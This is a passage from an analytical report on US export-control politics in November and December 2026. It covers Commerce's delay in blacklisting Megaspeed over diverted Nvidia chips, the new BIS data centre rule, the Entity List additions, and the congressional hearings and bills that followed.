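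The closest they come to an answer is saying that Nvidia reportedly added Megaspeed to its "no sell" list in June 2025. If Megaspeed could no longer get Nvidia's chips, a government blacklist might have seemed unnecessary. Stanciuc reported that an Nvidia spokesman also told The Wall Street Journal that the company had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that June.

A supplier's own ban is a poor substitute for a listing, however, because it covers only what that supplier sells and the supplier can lift it without anyone's approval. A listing also binds server makers and resellers. If Nvidia's sales continued until October 2025, as its general counsel's testimony suggests, a listing straight after the June visit could have stopped four months of them.

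### Trump stands by Lutnick

Trump did not take Bessent's side in public. The day before the CNBC interview, Curi (2026) reported his support for Lutnick in *Trump sticks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick despite Nvidia inaction*. On 20 November, a week after the interview, Trump said he still had confidence in Lutnick, according to Mollman. Talking Points Memo added "For Now" to the headline of *Trump Is Not Going to Pin Nvidia Blame on Lutnick* and mocked the president's "delusion" that his officials had done their jobs perfectly.

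Trump conceded that Lutnick "might have delayed it", which was the closest he came to accepting Bessent's version of events, but he stopped short of saying that Lutnick had disobeyed him. The word "might" is odd because, according to Axios, Trump had approved action in May and August and then had to decide again in November. Either he had not followed what happened after the earlier approvals, or he preferred not to be definite about it.

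Trump's continued confidence in Lutnick is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the Axios story, in which Lutnick repeatedly ignored a clear decision, because few presidents would tolerate that. His confidence makes more sense if Lutnick talked him out of the earlier approvals at their reported private meetings, or if Trump never said exactly what he wanted Commerce to do.

Still, Trump had reasons to protect Lutnick whether or not Lutnick had caused the delay. If Trump blamed him, reporters would ask why the president had left the matter unresolved for six months. Dismissing Lutnick shortly before he was due to testify would also have looked like an admission that something had gone badly wrong. Trump's support is therefore weak evidence about who caused the delay, though it meant that Bessent's criticism did not immediately affect Lutnick's job.

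### Bessent turns to Nvidia

By 15 November Bessent was focusing on Nvidia. In an interview with Fox that Sunday, he spoke of a "culture of non-compliance" at the company and raised the possibility that it had been pursuing "seemingly illicit sales" to boost its revenue and earnings. He wanted answers within ten days, by 25 November. CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) shows that Margaret Brennan, the presenter of CBS's *Face the Nation*, read these remarks back to him a week later.

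The deadline had no obvious legal force, since Treasury doesn't license chip exports and Bessent didn't say what would happen if Nvidia missed it. The government had better ways to get information. Commerce had asked for the company's Megaspeed sales records eighteen months earlier, and federal prosecutors can compel a company to produce documents. But Bessent wanted to know what Nvidia's managers had understood about their customers and whether they had cared, which was harder to find in sales records.

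On 20 November Bessent returned to CNBC after a trip to Asia with Trump. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said. "And the remote access has been curtailed." *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by PBS News, presents this as a statement that the government had done enough. The direct quotation supports that reading over Mollman's weaker paraphrase, that Bessent expected the proper restrictions to be in place.

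The day before Bessent called the restrictions proper, BIS had issued a rule on remote access, which explains part of his satisfaction. But Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, and a week earlier he had treated its absence as a failure by Commerce.

When CNBC asked Bessent whether he and Lutnick disagreed about chip exports to China, he replied, "I think we're all committed to following President Trump's instructions." He avoided the question, and may also have meant the reply as an indirect reminder to Lutnick, whom other officials had accused of not following those instructions.

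While Bessent called the existing restrictions sufficient, Trump promised more. At a press conference the same day, Trump said the government would not allow data centres "to go into other countries because China will take all of them" and threatened "tremendous penalties" for companies that tried. Bessent was in the room, but he told Brennan two days later that he had not discussed the policy with the president. He interpreted Trump's statement as a limit on American companies building abroad and said it did not reverse US support for data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

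On *Face the Nation* on 22 November, Brennan asked Bessent whether the government should blacklist Megaspeed while investigating it. He repeated that Treasury and several other departments had pushed for that. He then said the new measure on remote access "may be more important", according to Mollman.

There is a good argument for that view. A rule on remote access can cover every data centre that rents restricted chips to Chinese customers, whereas a listing restricts one company and leaves it free to rent out the chips it already has. The argument was also convenient for Bessent, because he could praise something Commerce had done while still complaining about its inaction.

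Bessent insisted on answers from Nvidia but was more careful about accusing it of illicit sales. He said the administration had been in touch with the temporary management, the lead directors and their lawyers, but had not yet learned what it needed. His deadline was three days away. When Brennan quoted his accusation, he said the important word was "possibility", and he spoke of finding the faults "if it happened". He wanted to know whether Nvidia's attitude to such sales had been "promiscuous".

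Bessent also wanted to know how far up Nvidia any responsibility went. He mentioned the possibility of "malicious actors down at the bottom of the company", according to CBS News' *Bessent says we "need answers" on role Nvidia played*. On 13 November he had dismissed Jensen Huang's private life as a distraction from the question of the chips, and he now suggested that Alice Huang was "kind of a canard" too. The next day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, who had been in charge when it sold to Megaspeed, in place of the temporary management that Bessent had been pressing for answers.

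Bessent wanted Megaspeed listed throughout this period and still said so on 22 November, but he changed his mind, or at least his tone, about how much the missing listing mattered. On 13 November he criticised the Commerce Department on television over it, and by 20 November he was calling the restrictions adequate without it. The new rule explains some of that shift. Trump's public support for Lutnick may explain some of it too, since Bessent had little to gain from continuing to attack a colleague the president had decided to keep.

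## 17 to 25 November 2026: the data centre rule and the blacklisting of Megaspeed

Bessent had a personal reason to speak well of the new rule on remote access because, according to Commerce, his own department had helped write it. BIS announced the rule in a press release dated 15 November, two days after he complained on television that Commerce "has the pen". The text went on public display on 16 November and took effect on 19 November, four days before BIS blacklisted Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

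The data centre rule is an interim final rule, meaning BIS put it into force before asking for comments. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to object, so some terms could still change.

### Who needs a licence

The rule creates two licence requirements, one based on where the chips are going and the other on who will use them.

Anyone who sends advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs a licence. BIS believes these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.

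The requirement based on users applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. Companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo also count. BIS promises case-by-case review here too.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the score that BIS uses for single chips, added up over all the chips involved. Using the scores given earlier, that comes to:

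- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- B200 (Blackwell): 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

At eight chips to a server, 333 B200s fill about 42 servers. They would cost about $17 million, on the rough assumption that each chip and its share of the server cost $50,000. Megaspeed's records list a single order for Blackwell-generation systems worth $804 million. The threshold therefore lets a small Chinese company rent a modest cluster, but contracts of the size Megaspeed reportedly signed would far exceed it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites that work as one system.

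The rule covers remote access indirectly. BIS still licenses the chips and their use in a data centre, not each customer's connection. An operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence for the change of use, even though the chips haven't moved.

The table shows how this works for a shipment of B200s.

| Who receives the chips, and for whom | Before 19 November | From 19 November |
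|---|---|---|
| Singaporean company in Malaysia, for local customers | Generally no licence | Licence, case-by-case review |
| Singaporean company in Malaysia, for Chinese customers above the threshold | Generally no licence | Licence, case-by-case review |
| American company in Malaysia, for local customers | Generally no licence | No licence, but reports |
| American company in Malaysia, for Chinese customers above the threshold | Generally no licence | Licence, case-by-case review |
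| Chinese-owned company in Singapore, for itself | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

A Chinese company thus has a better chance of renting Blackwells abroad than of owning them there. This makes some sense, because a data centre operator can cut off a customer who rents, while a chip the customer owns is hard to take back. But the rule still allows the business that Megaspeed was in, and lets BIS decide who may conduct it on a large scale.

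Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", which may be a weak deterrent for an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of the old ones. Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. This could matter to Megaspeed, because renting out chips has been the obvious lawful explanation for its large payments from Chinese customers. That explanation would be a weaker defence if a court accepted a stricter reading of the old rules.

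Governments in the region reacted cautiously. Singapore's ministries said they were discussing the rule's scope with the United States and looking for ways to give legitimate businesses "trusted access" to chips. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the crackdown could "snuff out the region's data centre boom". That seems too gloomy if BIS grants most licences, but local operators are now at a disadvantage because an American competitor can receive the same chips in the same Malaysian industrial park without waiting for BIS.

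Malaysia's trade ministry pointed to its own permit requirement, which has covered exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025. The requirement took effect shortly after US officials visited Megaspeed in June 2025, so it may do little to help trace chips that left the country earlier.

### A Commerce rule from Treasury and the White House

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, two bodies outside Commerce. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for artificial intelligence.) Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, runs the council, which coordinates security policy for the White House. The press release therefore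 credits the rule to institutions led by two of the men who had reportedly confronted Lutnick on 5 November.

*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The rule is still legally a Commerce rule. It has a Commerce docket number, it amends Commerce's regulations, and both contacts it lists work at BIS. Treasury cannot issue an export control or order BIS to issue one. But the episode shows that Commerce controls the drafting by custom, and that other departments can draft the rules when the White House wants them to.

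This makes Bessent's complaint of 13 November look less complete. If Treasury could help write a rule that amends ten parts of the EAR, it could also have drafted the few lines needed to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. The likely explanation is that a draft was useless unless someone made BIS publish it, and that Trump settled this only on 5 November. In that case, Trump's inattention was at least as much of an obstacle as Commerce's control over writing the rules.

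The timing suggests that somebody had started drafting the rule well before that meeting, since the press release came only ten days later, which is very little time for a rule of this length. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the rule "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had expected some of its changes. Treasury and the council may have had a draft that Commerce would not issue. Or BIS may have done part of the work itself, in which case the press release understates its staff's role.

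Commerce gave no reason for naming the authors. The sentence reads more like a disclaimer than a thank-you, because departments seldom say publicly that someone else wrote their regulations, and because naming the authors also showed Nvidia, Singapore and Beijing whom to blame. Treasury may, however, have asked for the credit.

The rule leaves Lutnick with the power to add countries to the five, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Rubio holds both posts. Treasury, which had supposedly helped write the rule, gave itself no part in that decision.

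### Seven companies on the Entity List

BIS filed the listing on Monday 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, and it took effect immediately, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). The Federal Register published it on 25 November. Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, noted that Reuters called it the first addition to the list since October 2025.

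ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes six of the seven companies as belonging to Megaspeed's group. The seventh, Apex, is Megaspeed's largest known customer.

| Company | Country given by BIS | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Main company |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's owner |
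| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
| Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary that bought much of the equipment |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Affiliate |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Affiliate |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Affiliate |

One entry is puzzling because "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian. BIS may have classified the company by an address in Malaysia rather than by its place of registration.

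The stated ground is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place or specify which chips might have been diverted. The regulations would also have allowed BIS to list the companies for past conduct. Officials may have chosen the more cautious ground because their evidence was incomplete, or to avoid making factual claims that defence lawyers could use in a later criminal trial.

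The same choice makes it harder to justify the delay by a lack of evidence, because Commerce had inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive by the summer of 2025.

All seven entries require a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. The rule attributes the decision to the End-User Review Committee. The rule came eighteen days after Trump reportedly said "Let's get it done", so the committee and BIS's drafters could work quickly when required to.

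Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights and reputation. Even if Apex never diverted chips, the listing could stand, because it rests on what Apex might do. The listing is also awkward for Commerce, because BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 AI chips to Alibaba in China by May, then blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary as a diversion risk six months later. Alibaba itself is not on the Entity List, and Apex's listing doesn't extend to its parent, nor would it have under the suspended affiliates rule.

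Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the following day that his government did not want the country "used and abused as a conduit" for evading American controls. He added that Singapore's own investigation and its talks with US authorities were continuing.

### Does the listing cover a chip made in Taiwan?

Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that the listing barred the company from "U.S.-made semiconductors". Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a ban on American-made chips alone would not cover nearly everything Megaspeed wanted to buy.

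Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who had criticised the H200 approvals, thought the listing might have this gap because Megaspeed's entry has no numbered footnote. Some entries on the Entity List carry a footnote that applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule to the company, so its suppliers need a licence even for many goods made abroad with US technology. BIS used "footnote 4" in October 2023 for 13 Chinese organisations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Foreign factories then needed a licence to send chips to them.

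BIS replied that it didn't need one, because its existing rules for advanced chips already cover those made abroad.

The listing requires a licence only for goods "subject to the EAR". The two sides disagree about whether that includes a B200 that is made in Taiwan, built into a server by a Taiwanese company and shipped to Megaspeed in Singapore without entering the United States.

On McGuire's reading, the footnote would have brought the chip under American jurisdiction. Without it, the B200 is a foreign product moving between two foreign countries, so the server maker can deliver it to a blacklisted company without a BIS licence.

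On BIS's reading, the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule does the job. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* sets out its two tests, and a foreign-made item has to meet both:

- Product: the item must be of a controlled type and made with certain US technology or software. Data-centre chips with a score of 4,800 or more are in the strictest category, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The B200 scores about 36,000.
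- Destination: the item must be going to a place that the rule covers. That now means anywhere in the world, so Singapore qualifies.

The chip is therefore subject to the EAR. Because Megaspeed is on the list, the server maker needs a licence, which BIS will presumably refuse.

BIS has the better argument for a chip like this one. McGuire's reading would also have consequences far beyond Megaspeed, because the new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia depends on the same jurisdiction over foreign-made chips. If a B200 made in Taiwan were outside the EAR, the data centre rule would not cover it either.

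Still, his worry was understandable. The worldwide destination test comes from the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, most of which BIS formally rescinded on 19 November. Anyone who thought BIS had rescinded the whole rule would have concluded that shipments from Taiwan to Singapore were no longer covered. Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS kept the test.

The objection is stronger for less powerful goods. A data centre also needs ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, much of it from Asian factories. These products fall below the thresholds for advanced chips, so the rule BIS relies on does not cover them. If they also contain little American content and do not come from the United States, a foreign supplier can probably still sell them to Megaspeed. A footnote would have covered many of these sales. BIS may have thought it unnecessary because the Chinese groups it listed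 in 2023 developed their own chips and needed foreign factories to make them, whereas Megaspeed buys finished chips.

### What the listing adds to Nvidia's own ban

Megaspeed had already lost much of its access to new Nvidia chips by the time BIS blacklisted it. Nvidia had stopped supplying it in June 2025, or in October if the testimony of Nvidia's general counsel is right. Since 19 November, the data centre rule had also required a licence for any sale of advanced chips to Megaspeed in Singapore or Malaysia. For those chips, the listing's main effect was to change the licence review from case-by-case to a presumption of denial.

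The blacklisting had more effect on Megaspeed's other suppliers, which Nvidia's ban did not bind. On 24 November, Faisal reported, Nvidia's directory still named Megaspeed as an official cloud partner. The page may have been out of date, but a reseller who checked it would have seen Megaspeed recommended, when the page should have carried a warning. The Entity List is public, and exporters routinely check their customers against it.

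The listing also covers Apex, and whether Nvidia had stopped supplying that company is not publicly known.

The listing should also make future cases easier to prosecute. Investigators now only have to show that a supplier knowingly sent controlled goods to a listed company without a licence, and no longer have to trace a chip to a forbidden user. The listing does not help the case about 2024 and 2025, because it does not apply to earlier sales.

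On 24 November Malaysia's trade ministry said that its investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. American law does not generally stop a Malaysian landlord from renting a building to a listed company. If operators follow the advice, Megaspeed could lose the space and electricity it needs to run chips it already owns. The advice would affect it less at its own sites, such as the large data centre it was building in October at Kota Tinggi in southern Malaysia. However, it would now need a licence for any American cooling or electrical equipment there.

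The chips already installed are the hardest to restrict. If Megaspeed serves Chinese customers above the threshold, the data centre rule gives it until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, which BIS would probably refuse to a blacklisted company. But the rule's stated penalty for continuing to serve those customers without a licence is future export restrictions, which Megaspeed already faces.

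## 11 November to early December 2026: Congress demands testimony

When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, members of Congress had been asking for well over a week why it had taken so long, and they kept asking afterwards. On 12 November, the day after Axios reported that Lutnick had stalled Trump's crackdown, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. These committees handle taxes and tariffs, so they have an interest in how the government collects its 25% share of H200 sales. But Democrats were in the minority on both committees and could not compel anyone to answer.

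Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick accusing his department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies. She also complained that Commerce had suspended its own inquiry after the Justice Department asked for the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Her second complaint is weaker than her first, because Commerce had a good reason to hand over the case if prosecutors wanted it.

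House Democrats are also asking whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*, attributes this to CNBC. To support the charge, the Democrats would have to show that the firm stood to gain from a particular decision, such as leaving Megaspeed off the list.

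Some House Republicans were already pressing Commerce before the scandal. Bill Huizenga had called Kessler's answers on Chinese-held Blackwells "unacceptable" in July, and John Moolenaar had long opposed selling China even second-rate chips. Cameron reports that Brian Mast, whose committee published the licence files, told Axios in early December that Congress had questions for Kessler too.

### Kennedy's charge against Commerce

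John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 22 November that he wanted Bessent and Lutnick to testify under oath before a committee, and that he would "ask them not to stab each other".

Kennedy also made a serious accusation, though the joke got the headlines. He said Commerce appeared to have let the Chinese Communist Party get around the chip controls, adding, "Either that or they didn't know what they were doing." But he then said, "It appears that they knowingly allowed this to happen." He stressed the word "appears" and, as Mollman noted, gave no specific evidence.

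"Knowingly allowed" can mean that officials knew Megaspeed was a risk and decided that the truce with China mattered more, or that they knew chips were being smuggled and let it happen. Some reporting supports the first reading, but no public evidence supports the second. By 1 December Kennedy had retreated a little. He spoke of an appearance "that the Department of Commerce is not enforcing America's export controls" and said he was not accusing anyone, according to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026).

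Senators have good reason to question the two secretaries together. Commerce denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick on 5 November, and Bessent has never publicly described the meeting. If both were under oath in the same room, senators could ask what was said and whether any department had formally proposed Megaspeed for the Entity List.

Kennedy later said that Congress should also hear from Marco Rubio, and that the three men were "just a start". Rubio may be the most useful witness of the three, because the State Department, which he heads, always has a vote on listings. He also oversaw the classified memo that reached Lutnick in May, and reportedly warned Trump in person. Kennedy doubted that the current Congress had time for this, but had a "strong suspicion" that Democrats would do it in the next one.

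Bessent gave four television interviews on the affair between 13 and 22 November. As of early December, he was not publicly known to have committed to testifying.

### Lutnick's hearing moves from 10 to 17 December

In November a Commerce spokeswoman said Lutnick had "proactively agreed to appear voluntarily" before the Banking Committee. The plan then changed repeatedly within two days.

| When | Plan for Lutnick |
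|---|---|
| 13 November | Public hearing on 10 December |
| 1 December, afternoon | No appearance on 10 December |
| 1 December, late | A rescheduled hearing, with no date |
| 2 December, midday | Sworn interview on 17 December, behind closed doors |
| 2 December, evening | Public hearing on 17 December |

Kennedy made the withdrawal public about an hour after learning of it. He called it "a huge mistake" and said he would vote for a subpoena. In a statement on X, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, called Lutnick's refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to force him to testify.

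Neither Lutnick nor his department has explained the change. In its press release announcing the new date, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) said only that he had agreed to testify voluntarily and would answer the committee's questions. Shortly after Scott's warning, a White House official told Axios that Lutnick intended to reschedule and was not refusing to appear (Lotz, 2026, *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors*).

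EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026) gives a different explanation for the withdrawal. The short item cites three unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the White House had first directed Lutnick not to attend. If so, the withdrawal reveals little about whether Lutnick himself was willing to face senators, and Trump's remark of 2 December, "I don't have to encourage him", omits the White House's role. The evidence for this explanation is thin, but the explanation would account for Scott telephoning the White House as well as Lutnick.

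Kight (2026), in *How Lutnick went from "no" to "LFG" on Jensen Huang testimony*, describes those calls, relying on a source close to Scott. Scott spoke to Lutnick several times on 2 December and repeated his threat of a subpoena. He then called Katie Bailey, the White House's director of legislative affairs. Within half an hour, and before telling Scott, Lutnick posted that he had "nothing to hide" and would see the senators on the 17th.

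A closed interview can be at least as hard on a witness as a public hearing. Investigators can pursue one line of questions for hours, and Jensen Huang's interview on 1 December lasted about twelve hours. Senators at a hearing usually get around five minutes each, and some use the time for speeches. But a public hearing lets Bessent, Rubio and everyone else who attended the meetings hear what Lutnick says and contradict him. The committee had not settled the format when Lutnick agreed to appear.

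On 3 December Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who leaves the Senate in January, moved that the committee authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear again. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that the motion passed by voice vote with no audible opposition. Scott had previously needed either a committee vote or the agreement of Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, but he can now issue the subpoena on his own.

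Trump called the vote "insulting" the next day and said he didn't see why the committee had needed to issue a subpoena when Lutnick had already promised to attend. Lutnick had said he would be there on 10 December, but the committee had only authorised a subpoena, not issued one. Political Wire's *Trump Says It’s ‘Insulting’ Lutnick Was Sent Subpoena* (2026) repeats Trump's mistake in its headline.

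### Kessler's summons and the records

When Lutnick withdrew, Scott summoned Jeffrey Kessler to testify in his place on 10 December. On 1 December it was unclear whether Kessler would appear, and there was no public report in the following days that he had agreed. Scott may also need Kessler's testimony less now that Lutnick has a new date.

Kessler would be worth hearing in any case. He runs BIS, and he reportedly told other departments' deputies that Megaspeed was "a decision for the secretary". He should know whether the chair of the End-User Review Committee ever circulated a proposal to list the company, while Lutnick might plausibly say he can't remember.

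Stephen Wilcox, the former BIS official, told Newsweek that there was already "probable cause" to subpoena Kessler and other senior Commerce officials. Probable cause is the standard for an arrest or a search warrant, but Congress can issue a subpoena on much less, as long as it is investigating a subject on which it could legislate. Wilcox also suggested calling the assistant secretaries and their deputies, which is sensible because they would know who took part in the decisions and why.

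Scott also ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro. According to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), the order covers:

- deliberations about the Entity List and about temporary denial orders
- any instruction to pause or limit an enforcement case, or to transfer it to the Justice Department
- messages, including those on encrypted apps, between Commerce officials and the three companies' officers, lawyers or lobbyists
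- export control letters issued since 1 January 2025

These records could settle several open questions about Commerce's conduct. The deliberations should show whether any department formally proposed a listing and, if so, how long the proposal waited. The instructions should show who wanted Commerce's inquiry paused. The messages would include the emails Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly sent to BIS in August 2025, and anything from the American law firm Megaspeed says it hired to review its compliance. The letters should show whether BIS ever sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed.

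Commerce can issue a temporary denial order without a vote by other departments. Such an order bars a company from receiving American exports, generally for up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. BIS has to show that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation, which is harder than showing the "significant risk" that justifies a listing. But if officials thought more chips were about to leave Malaysia for China, they could have cut Megaspeed off within days.

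If the records show that enforcement staff recommended a denial order and Lutnick's office refused, his position would be much worse. If they show that staff concluded the evidence was too weak, he would have a defence that Commerce has not yet offered in public.

### What Nvidia's executives told Congress about Commerce

Nvidia's executives faced about 25 hours of questions in the first week of December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). Huang gave a closed interview to leaders of two House committees on 1 December and testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

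Huang gave his most useful answer about the licensing deal in the closed interview. He said Trump opened at 50%, he suggested 15% and Trump decided on 25%. As Cameron quotes him, Huang didn't say when each figure came up. The 50% more likely comes from the H200 talks, with Huang proposing the H20 rate again, because Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had first asked for 20% on the H20. The 15% could instead refer to the earlier H20 deal itself.

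On the $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips that Nvidia sold in China in the quarter it reported in November, the three rates would come to:

- 15%: $360 million
- 25%: $600 million
- 50%: $1.2 billion

By Huang's account, the president and the seller settled the rate. In December 2025, Democratic senators asked Lutnick what part his department and other agencies had played in the H200 decision. Nothing in Huang's quoted answer suggests that any of them helped set the rate. His answer also helps the lawmakers who consider the payment illegal, because a percentage that the exporter bargains over looks more like a fee for permission, which the Export Control Reform Act prohibits, than an ordinary tariff.

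Huang also told senators that the government had never given him a defensive intelligence briefing about Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. In such a briefing, officials warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. If he is right, officials told the president and the Commerce Secretary about the relationship without warning him. They may have feared that he would tell her and expose the surveillance.

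Teter's testimony may prove more damaging to Commerce. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said on 3 December that Teter had testified the day before to having direct access to shape the department's export control rules before it issued them. Kim said Teter had also shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

This is Kim's summary, and the exact testimony matters. Agencies normally consult manufacturers on technical rules, because officials who misunderstand a product can easily set a limit in the wrong place. BIS evidently had particular products in mind when it set the January 2026 limits.

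Sharing drafts with Chinese customers is much harder to defend, because a buyer who knows which chips will soon need a licence can order them before the rule takes effect. Alibaba was an especially awkward recipient, since BIS later blacklisted its subsidiary Apex. Kim did not say which drafts Teter had shared, or whether anyone at Commerce knew. Nvidia is mainly at fault if officials gave it the drafts in confidence, but the officials share the blame if they expected it to consult its customers.

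Scott and Warren have since signalled that they are open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board.

### The bills

Some lawmakers asked how Commerce had used its powers, and others tried to take some of those powers away. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska made the narrowest proposal in the week before the blacklisting. His bill would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to blacklist Megaspeed and required it to restrict the company in the meantime, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*.

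The bill would have left Commerce free to reject proposed listings, but it targeted the department's control over timing, which had been its real advantage over the other agencies. The interim restrictions were the cleverer part, because they would have made delay hurt Megaspeed, when until then it had only helped the company. BIS listed Megaspeed within days, which made the bill largely moot. The regulations still set no deadline for circulating a proposal to list a company.

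Three broader bills have support from both parties. Mast sponsored one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, which his committee approved 42 to 2 in January. As introduced, it would require Commerce to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and a few other countries, and give Congress 30 days to object. The bill is modeled on the law governing foreign arms sales.

The bill would stop Commerce from approving such sales in secret. Commerce began approving H200 sales in December 2025, but the public didn't learn the quantities until November 2026. Had the bill been in force, Congress would have known about Tencent's 150,000 chips before BIS approved the sale.

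Blocking a sale would be much harder. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution, which the president could veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. In 2019 Trump vetoed three such resolutions on arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them. The bill would also have done little about Megaspeed, which mostly didn't need licences.

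The Chip Security Act is more relevant to smuggling. Huizenga introduced the House version in May 2025, with Moolenaar among its co-sponsors. The bill would make Commerce require advanced chips to have location verification before companies export them, and it would require exporters to report credible signs of diversion. Commerce could no longer choose to rely on sellers' and buyers' certifications of where the chips are.

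One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a server whose position is known. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Southern Malaysia is well within that distance. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

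Regular checks of this kind could have shown whether Megaspeed's servers were still in Malaysia, which investigators are apparently still trying to establish from customs records. However, a smuggler can disconnect a chip, and a missing response shows only that something may be wrong. The checks also do not show who is using a chip remotely. A duty to report would help with the first problem if it required companies to tell BIS about missing chips. Teter's testimony that Nvidia might not have treated 50 missing Blackwells as a sign of smuggling suggests that the law would need to define "credible" carefully.

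The MATCH Act mainly aims to bring allied countries' export controls on chipmaking machines, above all those of the Netherlands and Japan, into line with American ones, and to extend American controls to their companies if they don't follow. Commerce can already do much of this under the foreign direct product rule, but it can also decide to wait, for instance to protect trade talks, and the bill would reduce that freedom. Keeping the machines from Chinese firms for longer would also weaken Lutnick's argument for selling chips to China, which is strongest if those firms will soon make good chips themselves.

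In late November all three bills were on course to become part of the annual defence bill and could pass within weeks. OpenAI and other AI developers support them. OpenAI competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it has an interest in their passing.

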